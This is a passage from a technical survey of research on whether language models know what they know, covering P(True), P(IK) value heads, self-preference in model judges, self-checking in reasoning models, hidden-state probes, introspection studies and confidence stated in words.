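Their first tests used multiple-choice questions. The prompt listed the options as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the model had to continue with one of the letters. In this format the largest models were well calibrated on MMLU, on a varied collection of tasks called BIG-bench, and even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples.

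The letters help because the options are already in the prompt, each with a one-token label, so the model can put all its probability for an answer on one letter instead of splitting it among different wordings. Calibration was worse when the models had to write out the chosen option in full.

However, choosing among listed options requires only a comparison. A model can give option (B) a 90% probability because the other options are absurd, even with little evidence for (B) itself. To test whether the models could judge each option on its own, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU dropped sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the largest model gave the new option too little probability, and 20 solved examples did not fix this. The change makes some questions ambiguous, but the researchers judged that it made sense for the vast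 majority of MMLU.

The models did much better when asked about one answer at a time. For each question, Kadavath and colleagues separately presented the correct option and a random wrong one, and asked whether each was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated, except for overconfidence at probabilities near 0 and 1. So the trouble with "none of the above" probably came at least partly from that option, and not from a general inability to judge single answers.

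### The P(True) procedure

P(True) applies the same question to an answer that the model has produced:

1. Ask the model a question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", and sample an answer, such as "Sydney".
2. Write a new prompt that repeats the question and adds "Proposed Answer: Sydney".
3. End the prompt with "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False" and then "The proposed answer is:".
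4. Read off the probability that the model continues with "(A)".

The check takes only one pass over a short prompt. Kadavath and colleagues tried it on trivia questions (TriviaQA), passages with a missing word (Lambada), arithmetic, school mathematics problems with written-out solutions (GSM8K), and short Python programs that a computer can test by running them (HumanEval).

Without examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated. The paper calls this version "zero-shot", although the prompt still contained six general examples. Most scores were near 50%, and on arithmetic almost all were above it, whether the answer was right or wrong. But the largest model's right answers still tended to score noticeably higher than its wrong ones. Adding 20 marked examples from the same task made the scores reasonably well calibrated but improved the AUROC much less, so the examples had much the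 same effect as temperature scaling. Someone with a new kind of question and no marked answers can therefore use P(True) to rank answers, but not as the probability that an answer is true.

Showing the model more of its own answers also improved the ranking. In this version, the prompt lists five sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas", followed by a question about whether one of them is true. For example, if the proposed answer for the third US president is James Monroe, the list contains Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington. The list includes alternatives and how often each came up, so this version of P(True) partly measures agreement between samples, as self-consistency does.

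The list helped on all the short-answer tasks but less on GSM8K and HumanEval, where disagreement between the long answers is weaker evidence of a mistake. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models often wrote several different correct programs for the same problem.

As a practical test, they kept only the answers with P(True) above 0.5, which were substantially more accurate than the full set. The difference grew with model size. On the two long-answer tasks, the fixed prompt selected better answers than the 20 examples did. A cutoff of 0.5 is only useful if the scores are roughly calibrated. On arithmetic without task examples, nearly every answer would have passed.

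### Why a model's own answers are harder to judge

A model can often reject a random wrong option easily, but its own errors tend to be answers it rates highly. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a probability of 50%, "Sydney" 45% and "Melbourne" 5%. Nine out of ten of its errors will be "Sydney", which it rates almost as highly as the right answer. It then has to evaluate "Sydney" with the same weights that produced it. *Shaking to Reveal* (2025) similarly argues that self-evaluation should work if the model's probabilities match the truth, and that a mismatch may explain why it often falls short.

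Kadavath and colleagues also had models of each size judge answers from models of the other sizes. Answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whatever the size of the judge. This fits the explanation, but small models also make cruder mistakes. A cleaner test would compare how well a model detects its own errors with how well it detects equally subtle errors from another model.

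### Does judging improve faster than answering?

Kadavath and colleagues infer from two results that larger models improve at judging answers relative to their ability to produce them. The AUROC of P(True) generally rose with model size, even though larger models have to judge more sophisticated answers. The accuracy gained by keeping only answers with P(True) above 0.5 also rose.

The second of these is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gain depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Take a judge that always accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones:

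| Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gain in points | Gain as a share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 | 5% |
| 30% | 46.2% | 16.2 | 23% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 33% |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 | 44% |

The gain more than triples between the first two rows even though the judge is no better. The small models in the study answered nearly every question wrong on several tasks, so this effect probably caused some of the growth.

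Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, tested the idea on newer models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, again without further training. For each mathematics problem, they sampled 128 solutions, had the same model score them, and measured how much accuracy rose when they kept the high-scoring ones. With some scoring methods, the gain as a share of the possible improvement rose steadily with pretraining compute. The gain in percentage points showed no such trend. The table shows the same pattern for a judge of fixed quality, although the paper's filtering and averaging were more complicated.

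Yet if the errors become harder to spot, a model that keeps the same acceptance rates has become a better judge. Song, Zhang and colleagues found that the gain shrank when a stronger model wrote the solutions and the judge stayed fixed, and grew when a stronger model judged the same solutions. Larger models seem to judge answers better, including their own. Whether judging improves faster than answering depends on the scale used to measure them, since nobody has a natural way to compare a rise in AUROC with a rise in accuracy.

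In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight models with 3 to 14 billion weights on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tracked how well the models could recognise and produce them. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, and at some points they recognised facts at rates well above chance while producing almost none. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly.

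They found a similar gap in GPT-5.4. It was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. But the researchers supplied those scores, so this is closer to the True/False test than to P(True). Plausible false answers were also harder to reject. When asked which song held a given place in the weekly music charts, the models were less likely to accept another song from that week's top ten than the song that had held the same place a week earlier or later.

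The benefit of verification also depends on the task. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models judge their own and one another's answers on nine benchmarks. The "verifier gain", which is the gain in points in the table above, was higher for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for science questions and general knowledge. One can check a finished Sudoku grid without being able to solve it, whereas checking a date takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. Song, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that most models could not improve their answers to factual questions by judging them. This is compatible with the early recognition that Davidson and colleagues observed, because recognising the right answer doesn't help much if the model never generates it.

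### P(True) on newer models

Later papers often use P(True) as a baseline, with mixed results. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 for a yes-or-no version on TriviaQA, with Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) doing substantially better than Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Both figures are well above the average of 0.698 that Farquhar and colleagues reported across their models and datasets. However, the later results followed extensive experiments with the prompt, and the paper describes the method as highly sensitive to wording. The method also did worse on long answers, as it had in 2022.

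Some of the variation may come from differences in what researchers measure. For models that don't reveal token probabilities, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) includes a version that samples ten verdicts and uses the share that are "True" as the score, which allows only eleven different scores. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) uses the token probability when it is available and otherwise scores a written verdict as 0 or 1. With only two scores, many right and wrong answers tie, and a user cannot choose a stricter threshold.

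Another variation is to ask the model to reason before giving its verdict. Song, Zhang and colleagues found this more dependable than reading off the probability of "Correct", which sometimes gave no gain even for models with 14 or 32 billion weights. But after any long chain of thought, the probability of the final word is a poor measure of doubt.

### Do models favour their own answers?

Researchers also use language models to grade the work of other models, which has led to many studies of *self-preference*, the tendency of a judge to favour its own output. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes experiments from 2024 in which Panickssery and colleagues found that leading models could recognise their own texts and preferred them. Models that were better at recognising their own texts also preferred them more strongly.

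A model's preference for its own answers can be justified, however. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model comparing its answers with a much weaker model's may be right to prefer its own every time. Early studies did not separate justified preference from bias. Separating them requires an independent standard of quality, which is easier to get for mathematics than for essays.

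Lu and colleagues had such a standard, because every task came with a way to check the answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models, but slightly less likely to accept them from models in other families. A judge was also more likely to accept a wrong answer when its own solutions resembled those of the model that wrote it. The judge may be biased towards familiar reasoning, or both models may lack the knowledge needed to avoid the mistake.

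P(True) can still help flag wrong answers when a model favors its own answers. If the model overrates all of them by the same amount in log-odds, a score of 0.5 might become 0.73 and a score of 0.8 might become 0.92. This worsens calibration, but raising the threshold for accepting an answer corrects for it. P(True) becomes less useful if the model overrates its wrong answers more than its right ones, and the rise in false acceptances suggests that this may happen.

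### A second model as the judge

A model may have the same blind spots when judging an answer as when writing it, which is a reason to use a different model as the judge. Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models judged their own answers and the largest when they judged answers from other model families. These averages don't establish that a weaker model would check a strong model's answers better than the strong model itself, because the answers being judged also differ. A strong model's own answers contain few errors, most of them subtle, while the other families include weaker models whose answers leave more room for improvement.

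*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared agreement among several models with a single model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judging its own candidate answers. Agreement did better on all seven benchmarks. The paper concludes that a model cannot judge its own candidates. That conclusion is too strong, because the better method used more models and also replaced judging with agreement. The result is good evidence for using a panel, but it doesn't show how well one outside judge would do.

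*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) made a more direct comparison, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. A review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than a review by the original model in a fresh session. The two models found partly different errors, so one review from each caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not catch significantly fewer than one from each, so the improvement could come from using a more capable reviewer or from using a different one. A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than the original model.

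This preprint has a single author and incomplete records of the original model's reviews. It is also a poor test of self-judgement, because its errors were planted rather than mistakes the model had made and found plausible. Tan and colleagues provide better evidence for using a second model. They found that adding another model's internal state improved the detection of errors that the first model made every time.

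### Self-checking in reasoning models

Reasoning models often check their work before they answer. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from judging their own finished answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that a second check adds little because the same model has already missed the remaining errors once.

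The phrase count is a crude measure. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) is stricter and counts a sentence as checking only if it is meant to test something the model has already stated, which excludes "Let me think again." Some of the 96% may therefore reflect a habit of style more than actual checking.

A comparison of Qwen models before and after reasoning training partly supports the explanation. After training, the models solved more problems but accepted more of their own wrong answers, and their gain from self-judging fell. They became better at judging answers from other model families, so the training did not make them worse at judging in general. Part of the fall in gain could come from the higher starting accuracy, as in the last row of the table. That would not explain the extra false acceptances, which may come from subtler errors or a stronger bias.

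Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. When Davidson and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 on factual questions, the accuracy of the answers and the overall quality of the judgements changed little. The OpenAI models became more likely to accept both true and false statements. A model can use more reasoning to recheck a calculation, but not to recall a fact it never learned.

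A later check by the same model is more likely to succeed if the model has new information to use. *VeriHarness* (2026), which concerns long tasks where models can use tools, lists several ways to provide it, such as comparing several attempts and investigating where they differ, looking up a source for a particular claim, or following a list of checks based on past failures. Comparing attempts resembles the use of five brainstormed answers in 2022. Looking up a source can also expose an error that every attempt shares.

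Developers can also train the ability directly. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that this training made even small models much more accurate at judging their own solutions, and that the skill carried over to solutions from other models. The trained models also needed far fewer tokens to solve a problem. The paper attributes this to the models learning to check their work when an error was likely rather than routinely.

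## Predicting whether a language model knows the answer

P(True) estimates whether an answer the model has already written is correct. One can also try to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that the model will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues call this probability P(IK), short for "I know". A system could use it to decide whether to look up a source or pass the question to a larger model, without first generating an answer.

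### How P(IK) works

A pretrained model has no output for P(IK), so Kadavath and colleagues added one. Their *value head* is a small extra layer that reads the model's internal state at the last token of the question and turns it into a single probability. They trained it as follows:

1. Sample 30 answers to a question at a temperature of 1.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong. The share of right answers, s, is the target.
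3. Adjust the value head and all the model's other weights to lower the loss −s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p), where p is the predicted P(IK).

If 20 of the 30 answers are right, the loss is lowest when the value head predicts p = 2/3. For a new question, the value head gives p after one pass over the text, before the model writes any answer. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also reports training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains.

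Each question has a single P(IK), so it can't help choose between answers. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia half the time and Sydney the other half, the ideal P(IK) is 0.5, whichever answer the user gets.

A high P(IK) also doesn't always indicate knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite integer between 1 and 100, meaning a whole number above 1 that is not prime. There are 74 of them, so a model that picked integers from that range at random would be right 74% of the time. A P(IK) of 0.74 would then be accurate even if the model knew nothing about composite numbers. The same problem affects any question with many acceptable answers.

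### From trivia to other tasks

Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of P(IK) on trivia questions only, and another on trivia, arithmetic, passages with a missing last word, and short Python functions. The table gives the results for their largest model, which has 52 billion weights. AUROC measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model usually gets right from the rest.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
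|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Neither version was trained on GSM8K. The trivia version's ranking was even better on arithmetic questions than on trivia questions, but its Brier scores show that its probabilities there were poor. On missing words, both its ranking and its probabilities were poor. It gave nearly all of these questions a low P(IK), and its Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. The GSM8K Brier scores look better than they should because the model got most of those problems wrong, so a low P(IK) was usually right.

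The version trained on trivia was mostly underconfident on new tasks. Training on four tasks improved calibration on GSM8K, but the resulting model was overconfident there. Larger models were better at ranking questions from new tasks by how likely they were to answer them correctly, so there is some transfer. Reading P(IK) as a probability still requires labeled examples from the new task.

P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information, although the training questions included no supporting material. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Across the trivia questions, adding the relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer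 is easier to find in them.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also tested how hints for GSM8K problems affect P(IK), the model's predicted probability that it knows the answer. P(IK) rose as the prompt revealed more of a correct solution. Hints from the model's own failed attempts partly fooled it but led to lower scores than correct hints, and hints from other problems reduced the score. Since adding a hint doesn't change a problem's topic, the value head had learned more than which topics are hard.

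### Self-knowledge or difficulty?

P(IK) could work without any self-knowledge. Some questions are hard for every model, and a value head that had learned to recognise them would predict failure quite well. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, with the same architecture and 12 billion weights each. They pretrained A on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and B on one copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. In the trivia test set, 650 questions were answered correctly only by A and 826 only by B. The average P(IK) on these questions was:

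| | Only A is right | Only B is right |
|---|---|---|
| A's P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| B's P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model's average P(IK) was about 6 points higher on its own successes than on the other's. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, we would expect both models to average higher on the same set of questions, so it also reflects something specific to the model. But the difference is small, and the distributions overlap heavily.

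Even this small difference may not come from looking inward. Each value head learned from its own model's record, so it could have picked up that A tends to do well on, say, geography, as any outsider with the same record could. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained each model on the other's record:

| AUROC | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts from A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
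| Training starts from B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

B predicted itself better than A predicted B, by 0.026, while A had no advantage over B in predicting A. The researchers call this result mixed but encouraging. It may be that B is a slightly better predictor in general and that each model has a slight advantage in predicting itself. If these two effects add up, each is about 0.013, which is a very small difference to find in only one pair of models.

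### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues used the same kind of exchange to study a model's behaviour instead of its correctness. They fine-tuned models to answer hypothetical questions about their own output, such as what its second character would be or whether it would be an even number, without writing out reasoning first. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model still predicts itself better than the second model does, it may have *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

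Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights predicted its own behaviour on new tasks with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Since each model predicted itself more accurately than the other model did, the result can't be due to one of them being more capable. More training examples didn't help much, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

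Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, none of them to hypothetical questions. GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model internally computes its likely output, then uses that output to identify the property it was asked about. This would explain why self-prediction failed for long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review that the model had yet to write. Models also lost their advantage at predicting themselves when they had to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

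Binder and colleagues regard P(IK) as a variant of their task but acknowledge an important difference. The second character of an answer depends only on the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world. A model that correctly predicts it will answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital is still wrong about the capital. Computing the answer internally could usefully show how confident the model is in it, but confident errors would also get a high P(IK).

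Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Llama and GPT-4o are very different models. A model may predict its own behavior better than a very different model can merely because the two differ. They propose a stricter comparison with a nearly identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random initialization.

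Researchers tested 21 open models on pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which was grammatical. For each pair, they measured which sentence the model gave the higher probability, and by how much, then asked the model directly which sentence was acceptable. If a model has privileged access to its own knowledge, its direct answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The researchers found no such effect beyond what the similarity between models predicted. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) likewise argues that a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more accurate than the judgement of another model that sees the same prompt and output.

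Song, Mahowald and Hu don't refute *Looking Inward*, because they gave their models no training in self-prediction, and *Looking Inward* also found that untrained models did badly. A good test would repeat the *Looking Inward* fine-tuning with two nearly identical models.

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether a language model has better information about its own behaviour than other models do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own behaviour in altered situations, but a model trained on the other's behaviour predicted it just as well. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their past behaviour and predicted what they would do next. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4, an outside model that read the same records. But *A Positive Case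 for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour were more useful for predicting that behaviour than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Part of this advantage may come from access to the model's written reasoning, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any. None of these studies tested whether a model can tell in advance that its answer will be wrong.

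### Predicting correctness from another model's record

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict both their own and each other's success on MMLU. When the input included the answer, Qwen predicted both models' success more accurately, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to its greater knowledge of the subjects. When the input was only the question, as with P(IK), the two were about equally accurate. Llama reached 77.6% accuracy in predicting itself, and Qwen 78.2%.

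These accuracies are weaker evidence than they seem. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would score about the same. Comparing accuracies at this level is unlikely to reveal a small amount of self-knowledge. Xiao and colleagues found similar patterns in other model families and without fine-tuning, which strengthens the evidence, but AUROC would be a better measure here than accuracy.

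Their more useful result came from training one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the marked answers of eight models. They compared this shared predictor with eight copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on one model's answers. When the predictors were given the models' answers, the shared predictor's AUROC was higher by 0.041 on average. For Llama3.1-8B it reached 0.890, compared with 0.857 for the copy trained only on Llama's answers and 0.807 for P(True). So other models' mistakes help predict a given model's mistakes. The shared predictor transferred less well to new datasets, but recalibrating it on 5% of the new data reduced its calibration error to the level of a predictor trained on those datasets.

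### Reading the hidden state

P(IK) training changes all the weights, so it may create an ability that the model didn't have before. A *probe* is a small classifier that leaves the model unchanged and takes one of its hidden states as input. A hidden state is the list of numbers, often thousands long, that a layer uses to represent a token as the model reads the question. If even a simple probe can predict whether the model will answer correctly, the hidden state already contained that information in an accessible form.

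Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about the simplest probe possible. They took the hidden state h at the end of each question, before the model had written anything, and averaged it separately over the questions that the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly. The direction from one average to the other gives the score:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

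Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0), the midpoint is (2, 1), and a question with hidden state (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the right-answer side. The second number doesn't affect the score because it is the same in both averages.

Earlier work mostly probed text that was already complete. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones. Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the hidden state. These probes don't need answers labelled as correct or incorrect, but like semantic entropy itself, they should miss errors the model makes consistently. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model itself to judge its answers, arguing that models must be taught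 to know what they don't know.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reviews further studies with conflicting conclusions. Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that information about truth is concentrated in particular tokens, and that the hidden state can encode the right answer even when the model writes a wrong one. Seo and colleagues found that much of the accuracy of hidden-state probes comes from superficial patterns in the questions. Chi and colleagues found that a model's hidden states look the same when it recalls a false fact as when it recalls a true one. This probably doesn't hold in general, since Tan and colleagues' classifiers did fairly well on consistent errors.

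### Do probes carry over to new tasks?

A probe that has learned superficial patterns should fail on questions of another kind. Cencerrado and colleagues trained theirs on trivia and tested it on five other sets of questions, for six models with 7 to 70 billion weights. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models:

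| Test questions | Probe | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text classifier was mostly better than the probe on trivia but lost much of its accuracy elsewhere. The probe did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons on the four datasets between trivia and GSM8K. Training the probe on as few as 160 trivia questions gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full 48,540.

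Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, and these questions had the lowest probe scores. Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe measures confidence. They had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when training the probe, which would explain low scores, but these questions scored even lower than those the models answered incorrectly.

The probe performed close to chance on GSM8K, but hidden states may still contain information about success in mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on mathematics and programming problems and tested them on problems of the same kind, where most had AUROCs above 0.7. Probes apparently need training on mathematics to predict success in it. P(IK) fits this pattern, as its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.624 after training on trivia and 0.752 after training on a mixture that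 included arithmetic and code.

Reasoning makes prediction harder. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort on mathematics problems, and predicted whether the most common of five answers would be right:

| Reasoning effort | Success rate | Linear probe, AUROC | Small neural network as probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
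| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The linear probe gets steadily worse as the model gets better. The researchers argue that the information is still there in a less simple form, because the neural network recovers much of the loss at high effort. But this explanation is uncertain, because the neural network's performance fell further than the linear probe's when predicting the share of right answers on competition problems. Some of the information may well be missing, because whether a long chain of thought succeeds depends partly on what happens along the way, which the model's state at the end of the question can't contain.

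The competition problems also came with difficulty ratings based on the results of secondary school students. Linear probes on the hidden state predicted these ratings (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). Still, the probe trained on the model's own success predicted its failures better than the student ratings did, at every level of effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes' predictions to send each problem to a suitable model, and matched the best single model on one mathematics benchmark at up to 70% lower cost.

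### Whose hidden state predicts best?

A probe can beat a classifier trained on the question's text without detecting self-knowledge, because a large language model may represent the question's difficulty better than the classifier's summary of the text does. A fairer comparison uses another language model's hidden states. Ashuach and colleagues gave the same questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and trained probes on each model's hidden states to predict its own success and that of the other two. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states usually predicted its success no better than another model's did, which agrees with the results of Xiao and colleagues.

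They suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so whatever predicts one model's success predicts the other's nearly as well. They therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't, much as Kadavath and colleagues had done with the 650 and 826 trivia questions. On the factual questions in this subset, a model's own hidden states predicted its success better than the other model's did, for every model and dataset, but they had no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage was absent in early layers and began about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, which would fit a signal from recalling a fact.

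Ashuach and colleagues put the size of the effect at about 5%, which is the share of the distance to a perfect AUROC that the model's own probe closes, not a gain of 5 points of AUROC. In a version of the test that added a model with 32 billion weights, the advantage on trivia was 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. Their figures imply that the model's own probe had an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.57 on these questions, barely better than guessing. With the best layer for each model, the implied values rise to between 0.53 and 0.61.

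The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. The two models always have opposite results on these questions, so any sign in the other model's hidden states that it will itself succeed predicts the wrong result for the model being tested. This may explain part of the gap, and some of the implied AUROCs for the other model's probe are below 0.5. The hidden states still contain something specific to each model, but it adds very little to what another model's hidden states already provide, so someone who wants to predict errors can probably use whichever open model gives the best probe.

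### Familiar names and false answers

Part of the signal may come from recalling facts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for what carries this part of the signal in the network. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which are networks that rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning. They found that some respond to names the model can recall facts about, such as those of well-known athletes or films, and others respond to unfamiliar names.

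They then added these directions to the hidden state while the model was running, to test whether the directions affect its answers. Adding the "known" directions made the model invent facts about unknown names that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Adding the "unknown" directions made it refuse questions about names it knew, and also weakened the part of the network that normally fetches facts about a name. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because a probe shows only a correlation.

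The dictionary came from a base model, which had no chat training, yet its directions also controlled refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reused an existing mechanism. That would help explain why a probe can find signs of ignorance in models that never say "I don't know".

Anthropic's circuit study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), describes a similar arrangement in which the model refuses to answer unless "known entity" features override this default. The model can therefore refuse simply because no feature signals that the name is familiar, without having to detect a gap in its knowledge.

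This arrangement can go wrong because a model can recognise a name without knowing the requested fact. For example, it may have often seen a scientist's name but not learned the titles of her papers. If a user asks for one, recognising the name switches off the default refusal, and the model makes up a plausible title. Cencerrado and colleagues found a similar error in Mistral 7B, which gave the birth year of A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, as 1892 instead of 1882. The probe's score for this question was among the highest for any question the model got wrong.

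Familiarity may also explain why models predict one another so well. Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to their names and nouns, and found that these alone accounted for a substantial part of the probes' success on factual questions. Models trained on largely the same web text will find many of the same names familiar, so a signal based on familiarity can be real, and can even control what a model says, even if other models share it.

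## Confidence stated in words, and what training does to it

Most of the signals described so far need several samples, token probabilities or a probe. A user can also ask a chat assistant how sure it is. Researchers call a reply such as "90%" or "fairly confident" *stated confidence*. Any model that returns text can provide it, and it concerns the claim itself rather than one way of wording it. But the model generates "90%" token by token, like any other text, so the number may have little to do with the chance of an error.

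### Teaching GPT-3 to give a percentage

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, to write a confidence after each answer:

1. Divide arithmetic questions into roughly 100 narrow types, for example by operation and number of digits.
2. Have GPT-3 answer 100 questions of each type, and measure the share it gets right.
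3. Fine-tune GPT-3 to write that share, as a percentage, after each of those answers.

If GPT-3 got 30% of the questions of one type right, every answer to that type received the label 30%, including the right ones. A model that learned these labels perfectly would state lower confidence on the types it more often gets wrong, but the same confidence for right and wrong answers within a type. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" may get a low label because GPT-3 usually gets two-digit multiplication wrong.

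The training questions covered only addition and subtraction, with a median accuracy of 21%. One test used questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, on which the median accuracy was 65%. The other used multiplication and division. Lower is better in every column, and the calibration gap is a version of ECE with equally full bins:

| | Several right answers: Brier | Calibration gap | Multiplication and division: Brier | Calibration gap |
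|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, trained | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of "True", trained | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Probability of the answer, untrained | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| The same number every time | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

The stated percentage was clearly best on questions with several right answers. The probability of one answer is a poor guide there, because a model that can name many primes, for example, divides its probability among them. But on multiplication and division, the stated percentage was no better than giving the same number every time, and worse than both kinds of token probability. Lin and colleagues describe the confidence as moderately calibrated on new questions, which is fair for questions with several right answers but generous for multiplication and division. They also suspect that the model wrote only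 percentages that appeared in its training data.

Words such as "low" and "highest" worked about as well as numbers. Replacing the words with meaningless names worked slightly better, so GPT-3 seems to have learned what each label stood for without relying much on its ordinary meaning.

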